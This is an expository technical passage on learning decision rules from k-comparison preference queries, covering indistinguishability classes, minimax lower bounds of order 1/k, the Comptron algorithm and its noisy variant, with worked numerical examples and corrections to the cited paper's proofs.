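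Sertel and Slinko illustrate such questions with a choice between $120 in one month and the same amount split between now and two months from now. Here γ measures impatience, and they assume that the value of a payment is proportional to its size. Someone who prefers the $120 to $60 now and $60 in two months, but prefers $80 now and $40 in two months to the $120, has a γ between 1/2 and 2/3. The next question offers $72 now and $48 in two months, and tests whether γ is above or below 3/5 (the paper prints this threshold as 2/5). The three thresholds have denominators 2, 3 and 5, so the questions correspond to k-comparisons with those values of k.

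Sertel and Slinko also prove that, with three items, every ranking that satisfies their consistency condition fits some value of γ. The condition requires, roughly, that adding the same items to two bundles never changes which one the person prefers. With four or more items, a ranking can satisfy the condition and still fit no utility function, as in the example from Conder and colleagues.

### Exactly equal gaps

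Whether the class includes r = 1 depends on how the person answers when both sides have the same total. In the model that Bhatia and colleagues use, an error-free person always answers "yes" to a tie, so the learner can detect equal gaps by asking the question both ways round.

This contradicts Lemma 3 as formally stated, because the lemma's interval includes r = 1. Suppose the two gaps are both 0.80 under one utility function, but 0.80 and 0.76 under another. These functions meet the lemma's conditions for every k from 2 to 20, yet a single 2-comparison can distinguish them. The lemma holds if the ratios are strictly below 1. Bhatia and colleagues give the range as (1 − 1/k, 1), without the endpoints, in the sentence that introduces the lemma.

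The learner can still detect equal gaps if the person says "yes" only when the left-hand total is strictly larger, because it then gets two "no" answers. As long as the person treats ties in a fixed and known way, the learner can also detect equality at every other threshold. With k = 5, it can establish that one gap is exactly two-thirds of the other, because two copies of the larger gap tie with three of the smaller. If a ratio is not a threshold, the learner can only place it in an interval.

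*Witness-Certified Fair Division with Comparison Queries* (Yamagata and Sumita, 2026) makes a weaker assumption. It studies algorithms that divide goods among people by asking them which of two bundles they prefer, and it allows either answer when a person values both equally. An algorithm then can't be sure that two bundles have equal value. The paper shows that, as a result, no deterministic algorithm can always decide from comparisons whether a division is fair, meaning that nobody would prefer another person's bundle once some single item had been taken out of it. This holds even for two people who value every item identically and value a bundle at the sum of its items.

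Under this convention, Lemma 3 no longer needs an exception for r = 1. A person with equal gaps could break every tie in favor of x₁ and so give the same answers as someone for whom x₁ matters slightly more, and the learner could not tell the two apart. The person could also break every tie in favor of x₂, so equal gaps are compatible with the answers for ratios just below 1 and just above it. The classes therefore overlap at their endpoints. For example, a ratio of 1 can produce the same answers as a ratio of 0.95 or 1.05, although those two ratios never produce the same answers as each other.

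Arbitrary answers can still reveal a tie. Someone who always picks the left-hand side when the totals are equal will favor x₁ in one question and x₂ when the sides are swapped. If the person makes no errors, only equal gaps can explain this reversal. Yamagata and Sumita note that three bundles must likewise have the same value if a person's answers put the second above the first, the third above the second, and the first above the third. Under their convention, the learner may therefore discover a tie but isn't guaranteed to.

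The conventions differ only at the thresholds. Bhatia and colleagues prove their lower bound using two utility functions whose ratios are strictly between 1 − 1/k and 1, so how the person treats ties doesn't affect the proof.

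## The loss that no learner can avoid

A learner that has asked every permitted question may still know a gap ratio only to within an interval. It loses nothing if the same decision rule is best for every ratio in the interval. Otherwise it has to pick a rule that may be wrong. Bhatia and colleagues prove in their Theorem 3 that for every k of at least 2, there is a problem in which this uncertainty makes the learner lose at least c/k in expected utility, where c is a positive constant that doesn't depend on k. The proof uses only two contexts and two rules.

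### Minimax risk as a game

Excess risk depends on the utility function, which the learner doesn't know. Bhatia and colleagues therefore judge a learner by its worst case, in a game with three steps:

1. An opponent fixes an oracle, which is a complete set of answers to all k-comparisons.
2. The learner sees the answers and picks a rule from the decision class. It may pick at random, with whatever probabilities it likes.
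3. The opponent picks a utility function that is consistent with the answers and makes the learner's expected excess risk as large as possible.

In the third step the opponent knows the learner's probabilities but not the result of the draw. Let O be the oracle, U(O) the indistinguishability class that fits its answers, and q the learner's probabilities over rules. The minimax risk is then

R(O) = min over q of max over u in U(O) of E[err(f; u)]

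where f is drawn according to q and err(f; u) is its excess risk under u. The learner has every answer, free of error, so more data can't reduce R(O). The lower bound also holds if the learner knows exactly how common each context is.

Economists use the same idea when they study choices between policies or medical treatments. *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (Manski, 2019) defines the regret of an action as the welfare it loses relative to the best action in the true state of the world. The minimax-regret action has the smallest worst-case regret. Excess risk is regret measured against the best rule in the decision class.

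A cautious learner might instead use the maximin criterion, which picks the rule with the highest worst-case utility, but here all rules tie. Multiplying all utilities by the same tiny constant changes no answer, so every rule's utility could be arbitrarily close to zero. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, note that maximin typically gives no guidance when both available actions could turn out arbitrarily badly. Regret avoids the problem because it compares rules under the same utility function. The opponent gains nothing by shrinking the utilities, since that shrinks the regret too.

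### Two contexts and two rules

Suppose a car's camera can't tell a solid object from a shadow. In context x₁ there is an object on the road, and the car should brake. In context x₂ there is only a shadow, but a truck is close behind, and the car should keep going. The car can either always brake (f₁), which is wrong in x₂, or never brake (f₂), which is wrong in x₁. It has no other rule to follow, even though a person who looks at either scene knows what the car should do.

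The problem in Theorem 3 has this structure. The frequencies of the two contexts are

- 3k/(6k + 1) for x₁
- (3k + 1)/(6k + 1) for x₂

The gap at x₁ is 1. The gap at x₂ is either 1 − 1/(2(3k + 1)) or 1 − 2/(3k + 1). Each rule gains the gap of the context it gets right, multiplied by that context's frequency:

| | Larger gap at x₂ | Smaller gap at x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from f₁ | 3k/(6k + 1) | 3k/(6k + 1) |
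| Gain from f₂ | (3k + 1/2)/(6k + 1) | (3k − 1)/(6k + 1) |
| Better rule | f₂, by 1/(2(6k + 1)) | f₁, by 1/(6k + 1) |

The learner cannot use k-comparisons to determine which column it is in. Lemma 3 shows that all ratios strictly between 1 − 1/k and 1 produce the same answers, and both possible ratios lie in that range. The problem also has no third context that could be added to a comparison to make the answers differ.

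With these frequencies, the two rules are equally good when the gap at x₂ is 3k/(3k + 1) of the gap at x₁, a value between the two ratios. To test that ratio directly, the person would have to compare 3k copies of x₁ with 3k + 1 copies of x₂. That takes 6k + 1 places, more than six times as many as the learner has.

Statisticians call this argument Le Cam's two-point method. *Sample complexity of weak-signal latent-variable models* (2026) explains the usual version, which starts with two well-separated parameter values that produce nearly indistinguishable data. An estimator accurate for both would provide a reliable test between them, and no such test exists. In most applications, the two values must be chosen closer together as the sample grows, because enough data would reveal even a slight difference. Here the two utility functions produce exactly the same answers, so the bound doesn't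 weaken however many questions the learner asks.

### The best random choice

The published proof derives only the two losses in the table. A learner that must commit to a single rule should choose f₁, because it then loses at most 1/(2(6k + 1)), half the maximum loss with f₂. But the game also allows random choices, which reduce the guaranteed loss.

Let L₁ be the most that the learner can lose by choosing f₁, and L₂ the most it can lose by choosing f₂. Under any one utility function, at most one of the rules loses anything. If the learner chooses f₁ with probability q, its worst expected loss is therefore the larger of qL₁ and (1 − q)L₂. This is smallest when the two are equal, which gives

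q = L₂/(L₁ + L₂), with an expected loss of L₁L₂/(L₁ + L₂)

In Theorem 3, L₂ is twice L₁. The best learner chooses f₁ with probability 2/3, and its expected loss is 1/(18k + 3) whichever utility function is true.

A weighted average shows that no other choice does better. If the larger gap at x₂ has weight 2/3 and the smaller gap has weight 1/3, the weighted average loss is 2/3 of 1/(2(6k + 1)) for f₁ and 1/3 of 1/(6k + 1) for f₂. Both equal 1/(18k + 3), so every random mixture of the rules has the same average. The worst-case loss can't be below this average, which proves the theorem with c = 2/39 for k of at least 2.

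| | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies of x₁ and x₂ | 15/31 and 16/31 | 30/61 and 31/61 |
| Possible gaps at x₂ | 0.969 or 0.875 | 0.984 or 0.935 |
| Loss from f₁ if the gap is the larger one | 1/62 (0.0161) | 1/122 (0.0082) |
| Loss from f₂ if the gap is the smaller one | 1/31 (0.0323) | 1/61 (0.0164) |
| Loss from the best random choice | 1/93 (0.0108) | 1/183 (0.0055) |

For k = 5, the better rule gains about 0.5 on average, so the unavoidable loss is roughly 2 percent of what the learner could have gained.

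The probability of 2/3 also follows from a general formula that Montiel Olea and colleagues attribute to Manski. Suppose a decision-maker knows only a positive upper bound and a negative lower bound on the advantage of one action over another. The minimax-regret rule is to choose the first action with probability upper/(upper − lower). Here the advantage of f₁ over f₂ lies between −1/(2(6k + 1)) and 1/(6k + 1), so the formula gives 2/3.

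A random choice between safety rules can be carried out by dividing a population, as in the treatment problems that Manski studies. When neither treatment is certain to be better, the minimax-regret rule gives each treatment to some fraction of the patients. A car maker could likewise install f₁ in two-thirds of its cars and f₂ in the rest. If both groups of cars met the same mix of contexts, the average loss across the fleet would be certain to equal 1/(18k + 3). If the maker has to use one rule in every car, the guaranteed loss is 50% larger.

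A learner with beliefs about the gaps may expect to lose less than this. If it considers the two possible gaps at x₂ equally likely, it will choose f₁ and expect to lose 1/(4(6k + 1)), which is about 0.008 for k = 5. But the answers are the same in both cases, so they provide no evidence for or against that belief. The minimax figure is the smallest loss the learner can guarantee without relying on such a belief.

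### A larger loss from the same answers

Theorem 3 uses only two functions from the indistinguishability class, whose gaps at x₂ are fairly close together, but the opponent can choose any function in the class in the third step of the game. For even k, the class just below equality contains every ratio strictly between 1 − 2/k and 1, which makes the unavoidable loss more than four times as large.

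Let the frequencies be (k − 1)/(2k − 1) for x₁ and k/(2k − 1) for x₂. The break-even ratio is then 1 − 1/k, exactly in the middle of the class. As before, the gap at x₁ is 1.

If the ratio is close to 1, the gain from f₂ is close to k/(2k − 1) and the gain from f₁ is (k − 1)/(2k − 1), so choosing f₁ loses almost 1/(2k − 1). If the ratio is close to 1 − 2/k, the gain from f₂ is only slightly more than (k − 2)/(2k − 1), so choosing f₂ also loses almost 1/(2k − 1). With L₁ and L₂ equal, the learner can do no better than toss a fair coin, and its worst expected loss is

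1/(4k − 2)

Some functions in the class produce a loss as close to this size as one likes, so no learner can guarantee a smaller one. No function produces a loss of exactly this size, because the class doesn't include its endpoints.

For k = 10, the frequencies are 9/19 and 10/19, and the answers show only that the ratio is between 0.8 and 1. Either rule could lose almost 1/19, and a coin toss loses up to 1/38 (about 0.026). The construction in Theorem 3 gives 0.0055.

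Two contexts can produce a loss slightly larger than 1/(4k − 2). Maximizing L₁L₂/(L₁ + L₂) over the frequencies gives a loss of 1/(√k + √(k − 1))², with a frequency of ½√(k/(k − 1)) for x₂. The increase is tiny except at the smallest k. For k = 2 the loss rises from 0.167 to 0.172, and for k = 10 it rises by less than 0.0001. Both losses are close to 1/(4k) when k is large. For odd k, where the class reaches down only to 1 − 2/(k + 1), the coin-toss argument gives 1/(4k + 2).

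A loss this large can also arise without nearly equal gaps. Suppose x₁ is rare and serious, x₂ is common and trivial, and the person says that k − 1 mistakes at x₂ lose less in total than one mistake at x₁. The ratio of the loss from one mistake at x₂ to the loss from one at x₁ can then be anything between 0 and 1/(k − 1). If x₁ has a frequency of 1/(2k − 1), each rule could again lose almost 1/(2k − 1), and the coin-toss loss is 1/(4k − 2) for odd and even k alike. With k = 10, x₁ makes up 1/19 of all contexts. The learner knows that nine trivial mistakes matter less than one serious mistake, but the choice depends on whether 18 do, because a car that avoids the serious mistakes makes 18 trivial ones for each serious one avoided.

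| k | Theorem 3's construction | Whole class just below equality | Rare, serious context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/39 (0.026) | 1/6 (0.167) | 1/6 (0.167) |
| 5 | 1/93 (0.011) | 1/22 (0.045) | 1/18 (0.056) |
| 10 | 1/183 (0.0055) | 1/38 (0.026) | 1/38 (0.026) |
| 100 | 1/1803 (0.0006) | 1/398 (0.0025) | 1/398 (0.0025) |

The columns differ only by a constant factor as k grows. Bhatia and colleagues also show that a learner can achieve a loss of order 1/k, so a better construction could raise the lower bound's constant but not change its rate.

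### Within-context comparisons

With k = 1 the loss doesn't shrink. Suppose the object and the shadow are equally common. One utility function has a gap of 0.9 for the object and 0.1 for the shadow, and a second has these gaps swapped. Under both functions, a within-context comparison shows that the car should brake for the object and keep going for the shadow. The learner has to choose between always braking and never braking. The wrong choice loses (0.9 − 0.1)/2 = 0.4, and choosing by coin toss loses 0.2 on average.

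The loss grows as the gaps become more unequal. If one gap is 1 and the other is close to zero, a wrong choice loses almost 0.5 and a coin toss almost 0.25. Answers from more scenes like these don't help, because each one only confirms which decision is right in that scene. This is why Bhatia and colleagues describe the loss at k = 1 as constant. In this example, a single 2-comparison would remove the loss by showing which gap is larger, as it did for the three equally common clusters.

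The k = 1 result is closely related to results on language models, where standard preference data never compare stakes across prompts. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that no algorithm can always select the most preferred model from such data, however large the dataset, because the data don't show how to weigh performance on one prompt against performance on another. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, measure the loss as a ratio instead of a difference. In their model of training, the best reachable model can outperform the learner's by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of available response strategies.

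### When the bound applies

Theorem 3 uses a different problem for each k, so it doesn't imply that the loss in any one problem keeps falling at a rate of 1/k. The problem for k = 5 has frequencies of 15/31 and 16/31, and a learner with k = 31 can solve it by asking the person to compare 15 copies of x₁ with 16 copies of x₂. The answer shows which rule is better, and the excess risk falls to zero. For k = 31, the theorem uses a new problem with closer gaps and a loss of at least 1/561.

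The loss is unavoidable only if the decision class is also misspecified. With a better camera, the car could follow the rule of braking for objects and ignoring shadows, and the learner could find that rule from within-context comparisons alone.

Under the theorem, the loss can still be small when the gaps are nearly equal. Suppose the learner knows that the gap at x₁ is larger. If x₁ is at least as common as x₂, f₁ is the better rule. If x₂ is more common, choosing f₁ loses at most the difference between the two frequencies. For example, if x₁ has frequency 0.499 and x₂ has frequency 0.501, the learner loses at most 0.002 by choosing f₁, even when k is 2.

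A substantial loss requires frequencies that are further apart. Let the gaps be 1 and 0.99, and let the frequencies be 5/11 and 6/11, so that x₂ is 20 percent more common. The best rule is f₂, and choosing f₁ loses about 0.085. But a learner with k = 5 can't rule out that the second gap is as small as 2/3 of the first, in which case f₂ would lose about 0.09. Because the learner can't establish that the gaps differ by only 1 percent, it can't establish that the more common context should determine the choice.

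## How closely an algorithm can estimate the gaps

No learner can guarantee a loss that falls faster than 1/k. Bhatia and colleagues prove that a learner can achieve this rate with Comptron, an algorithm that uses k-comparisons to estimate the utility gap in every sampled context. The learner then weights each mistake by the estimated gap and picks the rule with the smallest weighted total.

### Comptron

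Comptron starts with n sampled contexts, each with two options, and an even k. It has three stages:

1. Find the better option in each context with a within-context comparison.
2. Find the context with the largest gap. This takes n − 1 questions, because the learner can use a 2-comparison to set each new context against the largest found so far.
3. Estimate every other gap as a fraction of the largest by binary search. Each question sets k/2 copies of the context against j copies of the context with the largest gap, and the learner chooses j to halve the remaining range.

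Let G be the largest gap and g the gap that the learner is trying to estimate. The total of k/2 copies of g is at least the total of j copies of G when (k/2)g ≥ jG, or g/G ≥ 2j/k. The third stage can therefore test whether g/G is at least 2/k, 4/k, 6/k and so on.

Suppose k is 16, the largest gap is 1 and the gap to be estimated is 0.7. Eight copies of the smaller gap add up to 5.6.

| Copies of the largest gap | Ratio tested | Totals | Remaining interval |
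|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 5.6 against 4 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 5.6 against 6 | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.625 | 5.6 against 5 | 0.625 to 0.75 |

The search stops there, with an interval of width 0.125, or 2/k. To halve it again, the learner would have to test a ratio of 11/16 by comparing 16 copies with 11, which takes 27 places.

Comptron returns the upper end of the interval, 0.75. In general, its estimate is at least the true gap and at most 2G/k above it. The learner gets the estimates only as fractions of G, which is enough to choose a rule.

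Each binary search takes about log₂(k/2) questions, so the total is of order n log k. For 1,000 contexts, Comptron uses 4,996 questions when k = 16 and 10,990 when k = 1,024, about twice as many for intervals 64 times narrower. Halving the interval adds only one question per context but doubles the length of each question in the search.

### Information that Comptron leaves unused

For ratios just below 1, Comptron does as well as any algorithm that compares only the two contexts. With k = 16, the highest ratio below 1 that it tests is 7/8, using eight copies against seven. This is also the lower end of the indistinguishability class just below equality.

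For most other ratios, 16 places allow finer tests than Comptron uses. In the example above, the learner could also compare three copies of the smaller gap with two of the larger (2.1 against 2), then seven with five (4.9 against 5). These comparisons test ratios of 2/3 and 5/7, narrowing the interval from 0.625–0.75 to 0.667–0.714. Comptron doesn't make these comparisons because it always uses k/2 copies of the smaller gap. Adding them would improve many individual estimates but not the worst case, because the interval just below 1 would still be 2/k wide.

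With k = 2, the third stage has nothing to test, so Comptron gives every context the same estimate, G, and the learner only counts mistakes. In the example with three equally common clusters, where one 2-comparison was enough, Comptron needs k = 4. It then estimates the gaps of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.3 as 1, 1 and 0.5, so the learner correctly gives up the third cluster.

### From estimated gaps to a decision rule

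A rule's loss is an average over contexts, so the learner can estimate it well from a large enough random sample without estimating any gap outside that sample. Similarly, a poll can estimate average income without predicting what any particular person earns. The sample must give good estimates for every rule in the class at once, which is possible if the class isn't too complex. Theorem 2 in the paper uses this principle.

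The errors in the estimated gaps add a second source of loss. Let f̂ be the rule with the lowest estimated cost on the sample, and let f be any other rule in the class. Then, with all costs and error rates averaged over the sample,

true cost of f̂ ≤ estimated cost of f̂ ≤ estimated cost of f ≤ true cost of f + (2G/k) × error rate of f

The first inequality holds because Comptron never underestimates a gap. The second holds because f̂ has the lowest estimated cost. The third holds because each estimate exceeds the true gap by at most 2G/k, and an estimate adds to the cost of f only where f makes a mistake.

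Now let f be the best rule on the sample, and let D be the largest difference, for any rule in the class, between its average cost on the sample and its average cost over all contexts. Moving from the sample to all contexts can add D twice, once for the chosen rule and once for the best one. The result is

err(f̂) ≤ 2D + (2G/k) × error rate of the best rule on the sample

The bound in Corollary 1 has this form. It combines Comptron's guarantee with Proposition 1, which relates errors in the gaps to excess risk. For a class of M rules, Hoeffding's inequality shows that D is at most √(ln(2M/δ)/(2n)) with probability at least 1 − δ. For infinite classes, such as all linear rules, a measure of the class's complexity replaces ln M.

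With 1,000 rules, 10,000 sampled contexts and δ = 0.05, the sampling term 2D is at most 0.046. If k is 16, G is 1 and the best rule is wrong in 10 percent of the sample, the second term is 0.0125. Four times as many contexts would halve the sampling term, but only a larger k or a better decision class would reduce the second term.

If some rule is right in every sampled context, the second term is zero. Every estimate is at least 2G/k, so only rules that make no mistakes in the sample have an estimated loss of zero, and the learner finds such a rule however inaccurate the estimates are. If the best rule is wrong in 1 percent of the sample, imprecise estimates can add at most 0.02G/k to the loss.

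The "best" rule here is the one whose mistakes cause the least total loss, even if it makes many of them. A rule that makes a hundred trivial mistakes to avoid one serious one can have a high error rate, and the second term may then be close to its maximum of 2G/k.

Corollary 1 establishes the 1/k rate, but a learner can sometimes do much better than one that follows Comptron's estimates. In the earlier example, where the contexts have frequencies 0.499 and 0.501, a learner that chose the rule for the context with the larger gap would lose at most 0.002. Suppose k is 10 and the gap is 1 in the less common context and just over 0.8 in the other. Comptron estimates both gaps as 1, so a learner that follows its estimates picks the rule for the more common context and loses about 0.098.

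### Why the estimates must not be too low

The proof of Proposition 1 needs the learner to overestimate the gaps, as the chain of inequalities above shows. Comptron does overestimate them, and Corollary 1 is correct as stated. The published proof has a sign error in its second line, which makes it seem that the learner should underestimate the gaps. Changing Comptron to use the lower end of each interval would make Corollary 1 false.

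Suppose the sample has eight contexts and k is 16. One context has a gap of 1, and the other seven have gaps of 0.24. The first rule is wrong only in the context with the gap of 1, for a total utility loss of 1. The second is wrong in the other seven, for a total loss of 1.68. Comptron places each small gap between 0.125 and 0.25.

The learner correctly picks the first rule with the upper ends, where the seven small gaps add up to 1.75, but picks the second with the lower ends, where they add up to 0.875. That choice loses 0.68 in total, or 0.085 per context. The best rule is wrong in one context out of eight, so the second term in Corollary 1 allows a loss of only 0.125/8, or about 0.016.

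Underestimates of the gaps fail because they can hide the loss from a rule that makes many small mistakes. The loss then depends on the error rate of the chosen rule, which may be much higher than that of the best rule. Using the lower end of each interval as the estimate can even prevent the learner from finding a perfect rule. Comptron's lowest interval starts at zero, so mistakes in contexts with very small gaps would appear to cause no loss.

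Midpoints still assign a positive loss to every mistake, but they don't preserve the bound either. If one gap of 1 is weighed against 15 gaps of 0.12, the midpoint estimate of each small gap is 0.0625, so their estimated total is 0.94, while their true total is 1.8. The learner would lose 0.05 per context, but the second term allows about 0.008.

### Comparing whole rules

Comptron's remaining error comes from the limit on question size. *Combinatorial Optimization using Comparison Oracles* (Cohen-Addad, d'Orsi and colleagues, 2025) shows what is possible without that limit. In its setting, there are n items with unknown weights and a family of permitted sets of items. An algorithm has to find the lightest permitted set using queries that each reveal which of two permitted sets has the smaller total weight.

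Choosing a decision rule has the same form. The items are the sampled contexts, their weights are the gaps, and each rule corresponds to the set of contexts where it is wrong. Comparing two such sets is an ∞-comparison restricted to the n sampled contexts.

Cohen-Addad and colleagues prove that on the order of n² questions, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to find the lightest set in any family exactly. With error-free answers, the learner would then lose nothing from imprecise gaps, only from sampling. The number of rules can be exponential in n, but the algorithm doesn't need to compare them all, because the answers it already has often imply the answers to further questions. Each answer is a linear inequality on the weights, and some inequalities follow from others.

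The algorithm doesn't have to recover the weights either. For cuts in a weighted graph, Cohen-Addad and colleagues point out that adding edges of tiny weight changes the graph without changing any comparison. The number of questions also doesn't measure computing time, which may still be exponential for some families. Similarly, Comptron easily supplies the loss from each mistake, but finding the rule with the lowest total loss can be computationally hard.

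### When some answers are wrong

Rob-Comptron is a version of Comptron that handles people sometimes giving wrong answers. Bhatia and colleagues assume that each answer is wrong with probability at most η < 1/2, and that errors are independent even when the learner repeats a question. The algorithm asks each question many times and uses the majority answer.

If the learner repeats a question R times, Hoeffding's inequality shows that the majority is wrong with probability at most exp(−R(1 − 2η)²/2). For all N of Comptron's questions to come out right with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

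R ≥ 2 ln(N/δ)/(1 − 2η)²

The calculation holds even though the learner chooses later questions based on earlier answers. As long as every majority is right, Rob-Comptron asks exactly the questions that Comptron would ask with error-free answers, so only those N majorities need to be right. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (Nowak, 2009) proves the same kind of guarantee for a broad family of search problems. The proof for Rob-Comptron uses a constant of 8 instead of 2, so it requires roughly four times as many repetitions as the following table shows. The table assumes 1,000 contexts, k = 16 and δ = 0.05.

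| Error probability η | 1/(1 − 2η)² | Repetitions per question | Total number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 36 | about 180,000 |
| 0.3 | 6.25 | 144 | about 719,000 |
| 0.4 | 25 | 576 | about 2.9 million |

A learner can use fewer answers if it doesn't settle each question before moving on. Nowak describes a "soft-decision" search, which gives every hypothesis a weight and adjusts the weights after each answer. A wrong answer only shifts the weights, so later answers can correct it. Under suitable conditions on the search problem, this removes a logarithmic factor from the number of answers needed. Nowak conjectures that algorithms that repeat each question and take the majority answer can't avoid this factor.

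For binary search, Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański (2021), in *Noisy searching*, give a method that needs about

(log₂ m + O(log(1/δ)))/(1 − H(η))

answers to find one of m positions, plus a lower-order term. Here H(η) is the entropy of the error in bits, so 1 − H(η) is the information in one answer. It is about 0.53 bits for η = 0.1 and 0.03 bits for η = 0.4. In Comptron's search, m is k/2, the number of possible intervals. The cost of high confidence is added once per search, whereas Rob-Comptron pays it again at every step. The saving is greatest when k is large and each search has many steps. When η is close to 1/2, however, the number of answers still grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2η)².

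None of these methods makes the final interval narrower. In the example with a gap of 0.7, a million repetitions would establish beyond reasonable doubt that eight copies of that gap outweigh five copies of the largest gap but not six. The interval would still run from 0.625 to 0.75, as it does when the person makes no errors. The share of wrong answers can give more information if the chance of error depends on the size of the gap, but not if it is the same for every question.

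The independence assumption is also hard to satisfy in practice. *Comparison Based Learning from Weak Oracles* calls it unrealistic for repeated questions and adds that repetition is often too expensive. Someone asked the same question 36 times will probably remember their first answer, and someone who consistently misjudges a comparison will repeat the same wrong answer. The paper instead models a person who answers only when quite sure. In Comptron's search, a refusal would suggest that the ratio is close to the one being tested.

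Errors confined to such close comparisons have little effect on the estimate, even if no query is repeated. For example, if the true ratio is 0.76 and the person wrongly says it is below 0.75 but answers the remaining queries correctly, Comptron ends with the interval from 0.625 to 0.75. It returns 0.75, which is only 0.01 too low.

*Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (2018) analyzes errors of this kind in a related binary search. The learner asks a person to compare pairs of classifiers to find out how the person trades off different kinds of classification error, and the person may answer wrongly only when the two classifiers are almost equally good. Once the search leaves the region where wrong answers are possible, correct answers move it back towards the true trade-off. If every answer is correct, the search can reach any precision ε with on the order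 of log(1/ε) questions, because the learner can always choose two classifiers that test a finer difference. Wrong answers in comparisons between nearly equal classifiers add a further error that more questions don't remove, and its size depends on how close two classifiers must be before the person may misjudge them.

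## When the problem is easier than the worst case

The 1/k lower bound comes from a problem with only two contexts. In a larger problem, the learner can include other contexts in its questions, and the answers sometimes reveal information about the first two that no question about those two alone could.

### A small gap that tips the balance

Suppose k is 3, the gap at x₁ is 1, and the gap at x₂ is either 0.95 or 0.7. The ratio of the second gap to the first is between 1/2 and 1 in both cases, so questions about x₁ and x₂ alone can't separate them. A third context, x₃, with a gap of 0.2 makes this possible, because we can ask the person whether it is better to be right in x₁ or in both x₂ and x₃. Together, x₂ and x₃ are worth 1.15 in the first case and 0.9 in the second, so the person will choose them over x₁ only in the first case.

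The learner doesn't know that the gap at x₃ is 0.2, so it can't conclude from the first answer that the gap at x₂ is above 0.8. Gaps of 1, 0.7 and 0.34 would produce the same answers to all 3-comparisons as gaps of 1, 0.95 and 0.2. But the learner can combine that answer with another 3-comparison, which shows that two copies of x₃ are worth less than one of x₂, so the gap at x₃ is less than half the gap at x₂. If x₂ and x₃ together are worth more than x₁, then one and a half times the gap at x₂ must be more than 1, which narrows the range for that gap from 0.5–1 to 0.667–1. If the true gap at x₂ is 0.7, the range doesn't shrink, because the gap at x₃ could be so small that even a gap of 0.99 at x₂ would fit the answers.

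This can be enough to settle a decision. Suppose rule f₁ is right in x₁ and wrong in x₂, while f₂ is wrong in x₁ and right in x₂. Context x₁ makes up 3/8 of all contexts and x₂ almost all the rest, while x₃ is very rare and both rules get it right. Then f₂ is better if the gap at x₂ is more than 0.6. A learner that knew only that this gap was between 0.5 and 1 could lose almost 0.25 by choosing f₁ and about 0.06 by choosing f₂, and even the best random choice between them could lose almost 0.05. If the learner knows the gap is above 2/3, it can choose f₂ and lose nothing. The third context hardly affects any rule's expected utility, and helps only by giving the learner another gap to use in comparisons.

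### Chains of comparisons

When two gaps are very unequal, a middle-sized gap is more useful than a small one. Bhatia and colleagues use this in Proposition 2 to show that Comptron, which measures every gap against the largest, can lose utility that a learner that asked better questions would keep.

Their example has three contexts with gaps of 1, 4/k and 2/k². One rule is right in x₁ and x₂, and the other is right only in x₃. The first two contexts each have a frequency of 1/(k + 8), so x₃ is by far the most common. For k = 20, the numbers are:

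| Context | Frequency | True gap | Comptron's estimate | Upper limit from chaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1/28 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1/28 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| x₃ | 26/28 | 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.02 |

The first rule gains 1.2/28 (about 0.043), and the second gains 0.13/28 (about 0.005). Comptron can't measure anything smaller than a tenth of the largest gap, so it estimates the gap at x₃ as 0.1, which is 20 times too high. With its estimates, the first rule seems to gain 1.3/28 and the second 2.6/28. The learner therefore picks the second rule and loses about 0.038. (The printed proof gives Comptron's estimate for x₂ as 0.2. Ten copies of x₂ tie with two of x₁, and Comptron counts a tie as "at least", so it returns 0.3. It picks the wrong rule either way.)

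A better learner compares x₃ with x₂ and finds that ten copies of x₃ are worth less than one copy of x₂, so the gap at x₃ is less than a tenth of the gap at x₂. Asking about the tie in both orders shows that the gap at x₂ is exactly 0.2, so the gap at x₃ must be below 0.02. The second rule then gains at most 0.52/28, so the first is better. No direct comparison of x₁ and x₃ could show this. The most informative one compares 19 copies of x₃ with one of x₁ and shows only that the gap at x₃ is below 1/19. The second rule could then still gain up to 1.37/28, which is more than the first gains.

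Bhatia and colleagues give Comptron's loss as 1/k, but their own formula comes to

(k² + 2k − 12)/(k²(k + 8))

The loss is of order 1/k, as intended, and always slightly smaller than 1/k. It is 0.038 for k = 20, where 1/k is 0.05, and 0.0094 for k = 100, where 1/k is 0.01. The chosen frequencies work only when k is about 10 or more, although the proposition is stated for every k above 2.

Chains can help with nearly equal gaps too. Let k be 20, and let x₁ and x₂ have gaps of 1 and 0.999. Questions about these two contexts alone show only that the ratio of the second gap to the first is between 0.9 and 1. Suppose there are also two contexts with smaller gaps, x₃ at 0.05 and x₄ at 0.002. The person says that one x₁ outweighs 19 copies of x₃ and that one x₃ outweighs 19 copies of x₄, so the gap at x₄ is less than 1/361 of the gap at x₁. The person also says that x₂ and x₄ together outweigh x₁,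 so the gap at x₂ must be more than 0.997 of the gap at x₁. A problem may not contain contexts with gaps of the right sizes, but the learner could invent some if the person can answer questions about invented situations.

### Choosing a rule for the whole class

Comptron produces one estimate for each gap, and the learner acts as if the estimates were true. A more careful learner would keep every utility function that fits the answers and look for a rule that does reasonably well under all of them.

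If the answers come from the true utility function u* and the learner may choose at random, the smallest loss it can guarantee is the minimax risk of the game described earlier. Bhatia and colleagues call this the local minimax risk around u*, written here as R(u*). Let C be the indistinguishability class of u*.

Theorem 3 concerns the worst u* in a specially chosen problem. For a different u*, the local minimax risk may be much smaller than 1/k. It is zero in the example from Proposition 2, because the same rule is best for every function in C.

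To bound this risk, Bhatia and colleagues use a "modulus of continuity". In mathematics, this usually measures how far a function's output can move when its input moves by a limited amount. Here the input is the utility function, which can move anywhere within C, and the output is the best rule. The modulus measures the change in the rule by the utility it loses. Let V(f; u) be the expected utility of rule f under u, and let b(u) be the best rule under u. For two functions u₁ and u₂ in C with average ū, Theorems 4 and 5 together give

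½ max [V(b(u₁); u₁) − V(b(ū); u₁)] ≤ R(u*) ≤ max [V(b(u₁); u₁) − V(b(u₂); u₁)]

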